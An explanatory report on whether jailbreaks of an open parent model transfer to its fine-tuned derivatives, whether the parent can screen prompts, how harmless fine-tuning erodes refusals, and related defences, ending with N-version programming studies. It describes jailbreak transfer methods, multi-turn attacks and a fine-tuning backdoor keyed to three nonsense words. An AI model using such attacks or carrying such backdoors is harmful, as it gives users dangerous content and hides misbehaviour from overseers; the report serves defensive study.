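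The transfer rate leaves out prompts that failed on the parent, so it doesn't measure how often the derivative answers them. Without that number, we can't tell how much the screen would help against someone who sends prompts without sorting them, or calculate a coincident-failure ratio.

A refusal-based screen could do somewhat worse than the joint rates suggest. The judge counted the parent as failing only when its reply was substantially harmful. If the parent gives a vague or useless reply without refusing, the screen passes the prompt on, and the derivative might then give the company's user a harmful answer. Tan's team would not have counted that as a transfer.

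However, some of the replies that the judge marked harmful were of little use. Two annotators read 50 such replies from a derivative of Llama-2-7B and found specific, usable harmful content in 37. The other 13 engaged with the request but stayed vague or wrapped it in role-play. Applying this proportion to that derivative's joint rate of 69% implies that about half of all the prompts produced something usable.

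A parent asked to label prompts as harmful or safe might also do better than one that answers them, as GPT-3.5 did in the SelfDefend experiments. Neither Tan and colleagues nor the other transfer studies discussed here tested parent models as prompted classifiers, so the rates in the table apply to a screen based on the parent's refusals. An attacker who knew or guessed the classification instruction could test prompts against the classifier too.

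### Does the true parent make the best source?

With the standard attack, prompts made on a model's own parent transferred clearly better than prompts made on unrelated parents. The difference was less clear with the strongest attack. Tan and colleagues ran it on each parent and tested the resulting prompts on derivatives of all the others. Many of these mismatched pairs had joint rates above 60%, while matched pairs in the comparable test ranged from 62% to 83%. Prompts made on Qwen-7B even worked more often on the derivative of DeepSeek-7B than on Qwen-7B's own. Llama-2-13B was the weakest source, averaging about 37% on other parents' derivatives.

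Much of the transfer in the strongest attack would therefore happen without shared weights. Not knowing the parent is a modest obstacle for a strong attack and a much larger one for a weak attack. Prompts made with a standard method on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B (a chat model trained on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared) worked on 40.2% of requests against derivatives of Llama-2-7B, but on only 1.4% against derivatives of Llama-3-8B and 2.8% against derivatives of Qwen2.5-7B.

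Models fine-tuned from the same parent also share weaknesses. Tan's team made prompts on one of five Llama-2-7B derivatives and tried them on the other four, with moderate but consistent success. Gupta and colleagues saw a hint of the same effect in 16 models that combine a language model with an image encoder. They attacked two at a time using only text, then tried the resulting attacks on the other 14. A single attack's success rate could range from 0% to 100% depending on the target, and it tended to be higher on models built around the same language model as the one attacked. An attacker who has only another company's derivative can therefore learn something about a target with the same parent.

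The kind of fine-tuning made a fairly small difference. Preference training, which rewards a model for replies that people or a stand-in for them prefer, had the largest effect. When Tan and colleagues added it after ordinary fine-tuning, the joint rate for their strongest attack fell from an average of 75% to 67% across the eight parents. The rate fell for every parent's derivative, by 5 to 13 percentage points. The reward came from a general-purpose preference model, so the result is little evidence of what intensive safety training would achieve. Storing the derivative's weights at lower precision changed the rate by a few points in either direction.

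The team also tried parents of other sizes, from 1.1 billion to 70 billion weights, and measured joint rates between 52% and 85%. At 70 billion they used only low-rank fine-tuning, so the effect of retraining every weight at that scale is unknown. Even the largest parents date from 2023 and 2024. Current chat models have been through much more safety training, so the same percentages may not hold for them.

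### Signs of transfer inside the parent

If a derivative inherits its parent's weak points, we should be able to predict from the parent alone which successful prompts will also work on the derivative. Tan and colleagues tested this with a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal state as input. They recorded the parent's state for each prompt and labelled the prompt by whether it got past both the parent and a given derivative. They trained the probe using some derivatives and tested it on one they had left out.

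For Llama-2-7B, the probe was right at least about 75% of the time from roughly layer 15 of 32 onwards. This held even when the derivative left out was the only one trained on mathematics, so the signal doesn't seem to depend on any particular fine-tuning task.

An accuracy of 75% is hard to interpret without a baseline, though. If only 24% of prompts work on both models, a probe that always predicted "no" would be right 76% of the time. For a closely related probe, Tan's team balanced the two classes in the test set, which lowers the accuracy of guessing to 50%. If they did the same here, the probe beats guessing but is still wrong on a quarter of the prompts. A prompt also has to work on both the parent and the derivative to be labelled "yes". Unless every test prompt had already worked on the parent, part of the probe's accuracy could come from detecting which ones had.

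Angell and colleagues provide stronger evidence for the role of representations, from a comparison of 20 open models and 33 jailbreak methods. The later version of their study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, finds that transfer depends on how similarly two models represent harmless prompts and how strongly the jailbreak works on the model it comes from. Both factors fit the results from the eight parents, since a derivative represents prompts much as its parent does and the stronger attack carried over more often.

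A correlation between similarity and transfer could have another cause, such as similar safety training. Angell and colleagues therefore changed the similarity directly, by training one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher) to harmless instructions. They also included the student's own refusals in the training data so that it would still refuse harmful requests. In the largest change, a Qwen student's similarity to its Gemma teacher rose from 0.28 to 0.42, on a scale where unrelated models rarely exceed 0.5. After this training, jailbreaks that worked on the student worked on the teacher more often, although the teacher had not changed and the student had not been trained on the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

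This shows that training on another model's harmless answers can increase transfer. It is slightly weaker evidence that similar representations are the reason, because the training also changed the student's style and word choice, and transfer did not rise exactly in step with similarity. Jailbreaks that asked the model to adopt a persona transferred far more often than those that hid the request in a cipher, perhaps because models process ordinary language in similar ways but differ in how they handle odd encodings.

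### A defence that changes the weights but not the answers

Tan and colleagues also propose a way to keep attacks on the parent from working on the derivative. Before fine-tuning, the company secretly rewrites the parent's weights without changing any of its answers. It then fine-tunes the rewritten copy, while an attacker can study only the public original.

The rewriting reorders the units inside a layer and reorders the connections to match. It also multiplies some weights by random factors and divides the weights they combine with by the same factors. In a toy model that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, the company could replace these weights with 20 and 0.3, and the output would still be six times the input.

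The defence cut the joint rate for the strongest attack from 76% to 26%, averaged across the eight parents. Adding 1,000 examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data reduced it only to 65%. The derivatives kept most of their usefulness. Their accuracy on school mathematics was 29.3% with the defence and 28.3% without it, while the share of valid Python code on one programming task fell from 83.1% to 80.0%.

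Why this works is much less clear. Tan's team argue that the rewritten model has a different internal representation from the public one, so an attacker can't exploit what the public one reveals. But attackers send text, and text has the same effect on two models that give the same answers. Gupta and colleagues prove this in a simple setting. Let one network represent an input *x* as φ(*x*) and compute its output as *w*·φ(*x*). A second network transforms the representation by an invertible matrix *Q* and adjusts its output weights to compensate:

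(*Q*ᵀ*w*)·(*Q*⁻¹φ(*x*)) = *w*·φ(*x*)

Immediately after the rewriting, the two networks give the same output for every input *x*, so every prompt that defeats the public parent also defeats the secret copy. An attack transfers badly only if the attacker interferes directly with the internal numbers, which a chatbot's users can't do. Any protection has to come from the fine-tuning that follows.

Reordering the units should make no difference. The usual training methods treat a weight the same way regardless of its position, so fine-tuning a reordered model produces the same fine-tuned model with its units reordered, apart from small numerical differences such as rounding.

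The scaling can matter because it changes how fast parts of the model learn. If the two weights in the toy model are *u* and *v*, one small step of plain gradient descent changes their product by an amount proportional to *u*² + *v*². This sum is 13 for the original weights, 2 and 3, and about 400 for the rewritten weights, 20 and 0.3, so the same training example changes the rewritten model's answers about 31 times as much. Most language-model training uses adaptive methods that even out the step sizes. Under a simple approximation of these methods, the change is proportional to *u* + *v*, and the rewritten model's answers still change about four times as much.

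The most likely explanation is therefore that the rewritten parent changes differently during fine-tuning and ends up behaving less like the original. If so, secrecy would matter less than Tan's team suppose, and the extra change might weaken refusals of plainly worded requests as well as stopping attack prompts from working. One of their own results is some evidence against this explanation, because varying the learning rate and the number of passes through the data for one derivative of Llama-2-7B barely changed the transfer rate. But those changes affected the whole model evenly, whereas the scaling makes some weights change faster and others slower.

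To settle the matter, someone could measure transfer to the rewritten parent before any fine-tuning, where it should be complete, and then track it as training proceeds. They could also apply the reordering and the scaling separately. The team did test an attacker who guesses at the secret rewriting and fine-tunes a substitute. The best of ten guesses gave an average joint rate of about 30% across three parents. This is close to what the attack achieves against the defence without guessing, so random guesses gain the attacker little.

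Whatever the cause, any benefit comes only from the fine-tuned model. Rewriting the parent model used for screening would be pointless because its verdicts would stay the same.

### Evidence that attacks often fail to transfer

*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) found far less transfer. It tested 13 open models with the kind of automatically generated strings that earlier reports had found to transfer strongly, and measured how much each string increased the share of 25 harmful requests that a model answered. Strings made on Vicuna and Guanaco models had almost no effect on six models that had received preference training for safety.

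Strings made on Llama-2-7B-Chat also failed on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and vice versa, even though the two models belong to the same family. Strings made on Llama-2-13B-Chat barely worked even on that model, raising the rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points. Meade and colleagues reproduced part of the earlier work and concluded that it had tested too narrow a range of models.

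The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different relationships between models. Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B share a name, a developer and much of their training data, but each was trained from its own random starting weights, so neither is a fine-tuned copy of the other. In the results from the eight parents, the prompts that worked on 40.2% of requests against derivatives of Llama-2-7B worked on only 0.6% against derivatives of Llama-2-13B. A parent and its derivative are far closer than two sizes of the same model, so the failure of prompts to transfer between sizes is poor evidence that a derivative will resist its parent's jailbreaks.

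The attacks also differed in that Meade's team wanted one string that would work on all 25 requests, whereas Tan's prompts were specific to each request. A single string is harder to find, and one that barely works on the model it was developed on is unlikely to work on another. This probably explains much of the difference for Llama-2-13B, where the standard attack in Tan's tests succeeded on 24% of requests. The studies also used different judges, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

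The direction of transfer also matters. Ball and colleagues found that strings made on Llama 3.2, which is relatively hard to jailbreak, worked better on the more easily broken Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's strings did on Llama. Many of Meade's tests measured transfer from a weaker model, such as Vicuna, to a better-defended one. Ordinary fine-tuning rarely makes a model harder to jailbreak, so transfer from an aligned parent to its derivative is usually to a model that is equally or less well defended. The drop after preference training in Tan's results fits this pattern.

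Where Meade's strings transferred, shared training data seems to have mattered at least as much as shared family. Strings made on Vicuna had some success against Koala-7B, which, like Vicuna, learned by imitating larger chat models. They also worked to some extent on MPT-7B-Chat, which has a different base model and a different developer but was trained partly on the same kind of user-shared ChatGPT conversations as Vicuna. They almost never worked on the Llama-2 chat models, which are closer to Vicuna by family than MPT-7B-Chat is.

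These cases don't isolate the effect of training data, because the models that failed had also received weaker safety training. Meade and colleagues favour weaker safety training as the explanation. Models that had learned to refuse only by copying examples were much easier to break than most of those with preference training, even when they refused plain requests equally well. The student and teacher experiment is better evidence that data matters, because the researchers changed only the student's training data. It involved models from different families, and training on harmless answers alone increased transfer.

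Training a model to imitate a robust one does not make it robust, though. Meade's team trained the raw Llama-2-7B on replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The resulting model refused plain harmful requests almost as well as the chat model did, but after 100 steps of the automated attack its rate of harmful answers had risen by at least 40 percentage points, while the chat model's rate had not risen at all. A company that trains a raw model on a chat model's answers should therefore not expect the two to be equally resistant to attack, even if they refuse similarly on an ordinary test.

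More recent attacks transfer better within families than Meade's strings did. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) describes an automated attacker that spreads its request over a conversation. It reports that after training against Qwen2.5-7B, the attacker had a success rate of 88% on that model, 64% on the ten times larger Qwen2.5-72B, and 43% and 45% on models from two other families. After training against the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, it did slightly better on the 4-billion-weight version (81%) than on the one it trained against (77%). The attack may transfer because it relies on a way of conducting a conversation rather than on fixed wording, which would make it less sensitive to small differences in weights.

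Prompts seem to transfer less well to the newest commercial systems. *JailBound* (2026) found that prompts developed on Qwen2.5-14B transferred substantially to several open models from other families, but much less to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The experiment could not separate the possible effects of better safety training, the model's size, and filters that the provider runs around it. A company that fine-tunes an open model has no such filters unless it adds its own. Its situation is closer to that of the forty derivatives, where the attacker has the parent's exact weights and the company has changed them only slightly.

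## Which refusals does fine-tuning destroy, and does the parent still catch those prompts?

Fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. Training a copy doesn't change the parent's weights, so it still refuses what it refused before. A screen based on the parent's refusals should catch most plainly worded requests that only the derivative answers. Published failure rates support this, although jailbreak prompts often get past both models. For many companies, the harder problem is that the parent also refuses some requests they trained the derivative to answer.

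### Refusals before and after harmless training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, drew up 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of prohibited use, based on Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. GPT-4 graded every reply from 1 to 5, and the team counted a reply as harmful only if it scored 5, meaning it carried out the request in full. After they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass on Alpaca, a set of about 50,000 general instructions and answers from which they had removed safety-related examples, the rate of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1%.

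That result came from Meta's recommended settings. With a learning rate 2.5 times as high and batches of 16 examples instead of 128, the rate reached 46.4%. Extra passes through the data made little difference.

Aliev and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues for a more dramatic claim, that low-rank fine-tuning on harmless data can raise harmful responses from under 5% to over 40%. But the low-rank model that Qi and colleagues trained on Alpaca reached only 25.2%. The closest figure, 46.4%, came from full fine-tuning with the more aggressive settings. The cited work therefore doesn't show the claim, though it may well be true, since some of Aliev and colleagues' own low-rank models exceed 40%.

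Their own measurements are more useful. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B separately on 22 harmless datasets and reported results for 12 of them. Their tables give 41.7% and 8.6% for what appears to be the same model, so the averages are probably more reliable than the individual figures. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) tracked Llama-3-8B during training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

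| Model | Harmless training data | Test prompts | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca, full fine-tuning | 330 policy violations | 0.3% | 16.1% | Qi and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca, low-rank | 330 policy violations | 0.3% | 25.2% | Qi and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 330 policy violations | 5.5% | 31.8% | Qi and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 datasets, average | AdvBench | 0.2% | 23.3% | Aliev and colleagues |
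| Llama-3-8B | 12 datasets, average | BeaverTails | 4.0% | 22.4% | Aliev and colleagues |
| Qwen2-7B | 12 datasets, average | AdvBench | 0.6% | 18.6% | Aliev and colleagues |
| Qwen2-7B | 12 datasets, average | BeaverTails | 3.6% | 19.2% | Aliev and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K | WildJailbreak | 10.5% | 22.9% | Fang and colleagues |

The models all date from 2023 and 2024, and the studies used different judges, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

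The amount of damage depends on the dataset. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical dialogues, and its rate of harmful answers to a set of direct requests fell from 4.5% to 3.1%. Training on OpenOrca's general instructions instead raised the rate on the same requests from 2.8% to 36.3%. A company can't tell without testing which result its own data will produce.

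Fine-tuning also weakens refusals more on some topics than on others. In Qi and colleagues' tests, refusals about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning weakened most, in both models and after training on every harmless dataset. Lyu and colleagues therefore built DirectHarm4, a test of 400 requests from four categories that had proved especially vulnerable. One of their mathematics-trained models gave harmful answers to 0.3% of AdvBench prompts but 11% of DirectHarm4 prompts, so a company that tested only on AdvBench would have concluded that its model was undamaged.

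The parent can be weak on the same topics. Before any fine-tuning and without a safety prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 1.9% of AdvBench prompts but 27.3% of DirectHarm4 prompts. Models may therefore tend to fail together on these topics even with ordinary prompts.

### Why harmless data weaken refusals

One proposed cause of lost refusals is similarity between the examples that taught the parent to refuse and the new training set. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested this by aligning two models themselves, both starting from the raw Llama-2-7B. They trained one on 5,000 safety examples chosen to be as similar as possible to Alpaca and the other on 5,000 chosen to be as different as possible, then trained both on Alpaca.

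Harmful answers rose from 7.0% to 44.7% in the high-similarity model and from 6.7% to 39.7% in the low-similarity one. Similarity accounts for about 5 percentage points of a rise of more than 30. The quantity of safety data mattered more. In a model that had seen all 7,700 or so safety examples, harmful answers rose only to 32.3%. The effect of similarity also isn't consistent, because with 1,000 safety examples, a random selection did worse than either the high- or low-similarity selection.

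Prompt format makes a much larger difference. A chatbot usually wraps each message in a template, which can include role markers and a system prompt. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics using the Alpaca template. When they tested it with the same template on the harmful prompts in DirectHarm4, it gave harmful answers 46.4% of the time. The rate was 8.1% with a plain chat template and at most 2% with Meta's recommended safety prompt. The weights were identical in all three tests, so changing the format alone restored most of the lost refusals.

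Changing the template is not enough. A model trained with the plain chat template failed more often with the Alpaca template (20.5%) than with its own (11.0%). Including the safety prompt in training does not help either. When a model was trained and tested with that prompt, its failure rate rose from 0% to 18.1%. The team's remedy is to train without a safety prompt and add one at deployment. That cut the failure rate to 1.1%, while accuracy on mathematics fell from 33.5% to 30.0%.

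The form of the answers also seems to matter. Hsiung and colleagues trained their most heavily aligned model on only 100 harmless Alpaca examples that asked for lists, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 3.3% to 69.7%. This is plausibly because whether a model refuses depends largely on the first few words of its reply. Training that makes every reply begin with a list or a worked solution would then displace refusals without teaching the model anything about harm.

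If refusals occupied their own part of the weights, an engineer could protect that part during fine-tuning. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a region in five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each raw model's weights from its aligned version's and found the strongest directions of that change. If the columns of *U* are those directions, any later training update Δ splits into a part along them and a part outside them:

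Δ = *UU*ᵀΔ + (Δ − *UU*ᵀΔ)

They then trained the aligned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, and removed the directions that made up the first part of the update. Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy both fell, whereas removing directions specific to safety should have lowered only harmfulness. Removing these directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones did, and reduced harmfulness no further.

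This is compatible with the refusal direction described earlier, because a single direction in a model's internal state can control refusal even if the weight changes that disturb it are mixed with those that teach mathematics. The experiments cover only linear directions, so a more complicated separation could exist. The mixing helps explain why damage is hard to prevent in the weights. The template results explain why the damage is so uneven. Similarity between datasets seems to have only a minor influence.

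### What the parent still refuses

The failure rates before and after training are enough to show that most of the derivative's failures are acquired, meaning that they occur on prompts the parent refused. The share of prompts on which both models fail cannot exceed the parent's failure rate, *p*₁, so at least (*p*₂ − *p*₁)/*p*₂ of the derivative's failures are acquired, where *p*₂ is the derivative's failure rate.

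Llama-2-7B-Chat gave fully harmful answers to one of 330 prompts (0.3%) before it was trained on Alpaca and to 53 (16.1%) afterward. The parent therefore gave no fully harmful answer to at least 52 of those 53 prompts. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same minimum is 87 of 105 prompts, or 83%. For Llama-3-8B, the minimum calculated from average rates is 99% on AdvBench, 82% on BeaverTails and 54% on WildJailbreak, where many prompts disguise the request.

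These are minimums because the studies report totals for each model, not results for each prompt. The missing detail hardly matters on AdvBench, where the totals allow only a narrow range of values, but it matters a great deal on WildJailbreak.

As in the transfer experiments, the judges counted harmful answers, while a screen checks for refusals. The parent's average grade on the 330 prompts was 1.05, so at most 15 of its replies could have scored above 1. Even if the derivative fully answered all 15 of those prompts, the parent would still have scored 1 on 38 of the derivative's 53 failures. But a grade of 1 covers harmless deflections as well as refusals. One reply with that grade responded to a request to promote a betting strategy with advice on gambling responsibly. A screen that checks only for refusals would pass that prompt to the derivative.

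Lyu and colleagues ran a test closer to what a specialised chatbot might face. They had GPT-4 write 100 prompts that begin like a school mathematics problem and end by asking for a social media post that encourages something dangerous, such as drunk driving. The parent gave harmful answers to 0% to 4% of the prompts, depending on the template. Derivatives trained on mathematics gave harmful answers to 22% to 41% when training and testing used the same template. All 100 prompts make the same kind of request, so the test gives little evidence about other harms.

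The parent's advantage grows when someone sabotages the training data. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. In another test, they hid the damage by training the model to answer harmful prompts that ended in three nonsense words and refuse those that didn't. The resulting model gave harmful answers to only 4.2% of prompts without the words, so it could have passed a safety check, but to 63.3% of prompts with them. The parent wasn't trained on those words, so it should treat them as gibberish and refuse the request as usual.

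### Conditions that change the parent's verdict

A model's refusals can change even when its weights don't, because they also depend on the text around the user's message. On DirectHarm4, Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers ranged from 0% to 16.3% across five templates before any fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 27.3% to 0.8% when Lyu and colleagues added a safety prompt. An engineer who screens prompts with the parent but uses the derivative's template, to keep the two models consistent, could lose much of the protection. The parent should receive the user's message in its own recommended format, with a safety prompt.

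Random sampling can also change which prompts a model fails on, even when its average failure rate stays steady. In the medical-dialogue experiment, the team ran the parent five times at a temperature of 0.7. Its failure rate on DirectHarm4 varied by only about half a percentage point, but it could have failed on different prompts each time.

Long conversations are a larger gap in the evidence, since the tests above mostly use single requests. A user might spend several turns discussing a fictional burglary with the derivative and then type "and how would he open it?" A parent given only that last message has no reason to refuse. If it is given the whole conversation, its input includes the derivative's earlier replies, which it might never have written itself, and those compliant answers could make it more likely to comply too.

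The argument also fails when the fine-tuned model's new knowledge makes an answer dangerous, as with the request about hiding "haircuts" in asset valuations. The mathematics test doesn't address this, because a reader doesn't need mathematics to recognise the harm in a post promoting drunk driving. A company that has trained a model on specialist chemistry or banking documents would need test prompts written by people who know those fields.

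### Keeping the parent out of the training

A parent screen works only while the parent keeps its refusals. Evidence for this comes from Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, who used a reference model to filter training data, not users' messages. Their method estimates how much each training example would weaken refusals. They define a safety score *S* on a harmful prompt as the reference model's raw score for starting its reply with "I", as in "I cannot", minus its score for starting with "Sure". If training on example *x* moves the weights by −η*g*(*x*), where η is the learning rate, then *S* changes by approximately

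−η *g*(*x*) · ∇*S*

∇*S* is the direction in which *S* rises fastest, so an example with a large positive *g*(*x*) · ∇*S* would push the model towards "Sure". The method removes such examples before training.

The filter worked well with a sound reference model. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful answers raised its compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 98%. After training on a filtered version of the same data, its compliance was 1%.

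They then replaced the reference with models from successive stages of fine-tuning and used each one to filter training data for a fresh copy of the original model. References trained only on harmless data still filtered reliably. References that had trained on harmful examples no longer separated harmful examples from harmless ones, and the models trained on the data they selected also became highly harmful.

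The harmless training in that experiment had not damaged the references' refusals, so the result does not show that every change ruins a reference. But a company rarely knows in advance whether its data will damage refusals, and the simplest precaution is to leave the screen's copy of the model unchanged. With low-rank fine-tuning, that means switching off the correction whenever the shared weights act as the screen. If an engineer leaves it on, or retrains the screen on the company's data to reduce false alarms, the screen can start to miss the acquired failures too, which makes them joint failures.

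### Legitimate requests that the parent blocks

Developers may fine-tune a model to remove some of its parent's refusals. A hospital, for example, might train a model to discuss lethal drug doses with pharmacists. When the parent refuses a prompt and the derivative answers it, fine-tuning may have caused a failure or made the intended improvement, and the screen blocks the prompt in either case.

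Even a low rate of false refusals can outweigh the harm prevented. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 messages a day, of which ten are harmful, and the derivative would answer four of those. If the parent refuses 1% of the harmless messages, the screen prevents at most four harmful answers but blocks about 100 harmless messages. At the rates in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, it would block between 26 and about 4,000. Ordinary customer messages probably trigger fewer refusals than test prompts do, while messages to a medical or security model may trigger more, so a company would have to measure the rate on its own traffic.

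The safety prompt that reduces the parent's misses may increase its false alarms. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, the prompt lowered the untuned Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy on easy multiple-choice science questions from 57% to 35%. Such a large drop is a good reason to count false alarms with the exact prompt the screen will use, although a wrong answer is not a refusal and the screen discards the parent's answers anyway.

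The screen won't restore caution that doesn't involve refusing. When Qi and colleagues asked the original GPT-3.5 Turbo for court cases on fair use, it gave invented examples, while a version trained on harmful data cited real ones. The screen would pass such a prompt on, so the user would still get the specialised model's reply.

### Restoring refusals in the derivative

Aliev and colleagues' HyperSafe attaches a small network to the derivative instead of running a second full model. This network, about 3% to 4% of the derivative's size, reads the derivative's internal state and triggers a fixed refusal when it classifies a prompt as harmful. To avoid training a small network for every new derivative, the team used 18 fine-tuned models to train another network that generates the small network's weights. Its input is the new derivative's average internal state on 50 prompts from the derivative's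 own domain.

HyperSafe was compared with OneShot, which repairs a fine-tuned model's weights using a single safety example. The table gives averages for the 12 versions of Llama-3-8B. The row for the parent screen gives the highest possible rate of harmful answers, rather than a measured rate, assuming the parent blocks every prompt to which it wouldn't give a harmful answer itself.

| Protection | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI | Task score |
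|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3% | 22.4% | 22.2% | 69.3 |
| Parent screen (calculated limit) | 0.2% | 4.0% | 4.0% | not measured |
| OneShot | 0.4% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 54.0 |
| HyperSafe | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 68.5 |

HyperSafe's small networks learned from about 7,000 harmful BeaverTails prompts, which the parent screen doesn't need. The team tested the networks on plainly worded requests. The near-zero results on AdvBench and HEx-PHI, another public set of harmful requests, are more impressive because neither set was used in training.

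HyperSafe also blocks some harmless prompts. Prompts it doesn't block go to the derivative unchanged, so any fall in task accuracy must come from blocked prompts. On a news-classification task, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 90.6%, which implies HyperSafe blocked at least 3.5% of the harmless news articles.

The paper's comparison with Llama Guard 4 is less informative than it looks because the two figures measure different things. On BeaverTails, the paper reports 0.1% for HyperSafe, which counts harmful answers from the complete system, and 53.6% for Llama Guard 4. The guard's figure must count prompts it failed to flag, since the fine-tuned models averaged only 22.4% harmful answers with no guard. The fine-tuned models would have refused many of those unflagged prompts.

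Another approach mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data so that the model continues to train on refusals. Results depend heavily on the examples. Qi and colleagues added up to 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% to about 20%, still well above the original 5.5%. Lyu and colleagues almost eliminated harmful answers to direct requests this way, but their models still gave harmful answers to 12% to 14% of the disguised mathematics problems. When Fang and colleagues mixed BeaverTails examples into the training data for Llama-3-8B, the average rate of harmful responses rose from 6.3% to 31.6%.

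Fang's team did better by using the parent to generate the safety examples. They prompted it to produce harmful requests and answer them, used a guard model to find the unsafe answers, and rewrote those as refusals. These examples made up 10% of the training data. Across five tasks, the average rate of harmful responses fell from 6.3% to 0.6% for Llama-3-8B. For Mistral-7B, it fell from 45.5% but was still 13.7%. Accuracy fell little on most tasks, though Mistral's score on one language test dropped from 82% to 73%.

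For Llama-3-8B, most of the improvement came from the rewritten answers. When the team deleted the unsafe answers instead of rewriting them, the average was 5.0%. Rewriting them teaches the derivative to refuse requests that its parent would answer, which a parent screen would miss. On WildJailbreak, the parent gave harmful answers 10.5% of the time, while the derivative trained on school mathematics and the rewritten answers did so less than 1% of the time. A company that controls its own fine-tuning can therefore remove some inherited failures as well as acquired ones, but a company that has downloaded a finished derivative would have to train it again.

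## Do independently written programs fail independently?

Independently written programs usually don't fail independently. Decades before anyone screened one language model with another, engineers tried to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately. They hoped that where one program was wrong, another would be right. A parent screen also depends on the two models making different mistakes, but there is less reason to expect this because a derivative starts out as a copy of its parent. Experiments on separately written programs show how much failures can overlap even without a common origin.

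In N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in the 1970s, N teams work from one specification without talking to each other. All N programs run on every input, and a voter passes on the majority's answer. If three programs each fail with probability *p*, and their failures are independent, at least two of them fail together with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³

*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) gives an example in which each program runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the vote has about a 1 in 90 million chance of failing in a given hour. If they aren't, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

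Designers needed the assumption because testing can't establish such low rates. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, engineers would have to run ten copies for about 114,000 years, on average, to see one failure. Testing can't establish independence at that level either, because engineers would need a test of similar length to confirm that two programs almost never fail together.

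### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption at measurable failure rates. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other.

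Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different 200 for each program so that a shared set of tests wouldn't filter out shared faults. All 27 then ran on a million more random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from a thoroughly tested reference program's. If something unusual appears on the radar every ten minutes, a million such inputs correspond to about 20 years of use.

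Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 inputs, with a standard deviation of about 11. The observed count was 100.51 standard deviations above that. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

The overlap varied widely from pair to pair. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of those and 613 others. If the two had failed independently, they would probably have shared one failure at most. Program 8 shared no failures with program 24, also from Irvine, which failed on 260 inputs.

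One shared mistake was in testing whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. The points are in line if the angle is 0°, with that point at one end, or 180°, with that point in the middle. More than one programmer checked for only one of these cases. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on all 37 inputs that the second failed on.

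A shared mistake doesn't always produce shared failures, though. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made programs fail together on only eight inputs. Conversely, many of the coincident failures came from faults that looked unrelated. Finding out whether two components fail together therefore requires comparing the inputs they fail on, because comparing the causes can suggest too much overlap or too little.

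### Was the experiment fair?

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that the experiment hadn't tested N-version programming properly. They thought the student programmers had worked casually, with no required development standards. Joseph considered 200 acceptance tests far too few for life-critical software. Avizienis and Lyu added that the six-page specification left little room for diversity, and Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance.

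In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were better than those in the critics' own published experiments. Their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier study by Kelly and Avizienis, although that study may have used deliberately difficult inputs. The students had tested their programs before the 200 acceptance tests, which only checked that each program was fit for the experiment. Failures were correlated even between the programs of a participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience and a student with none.

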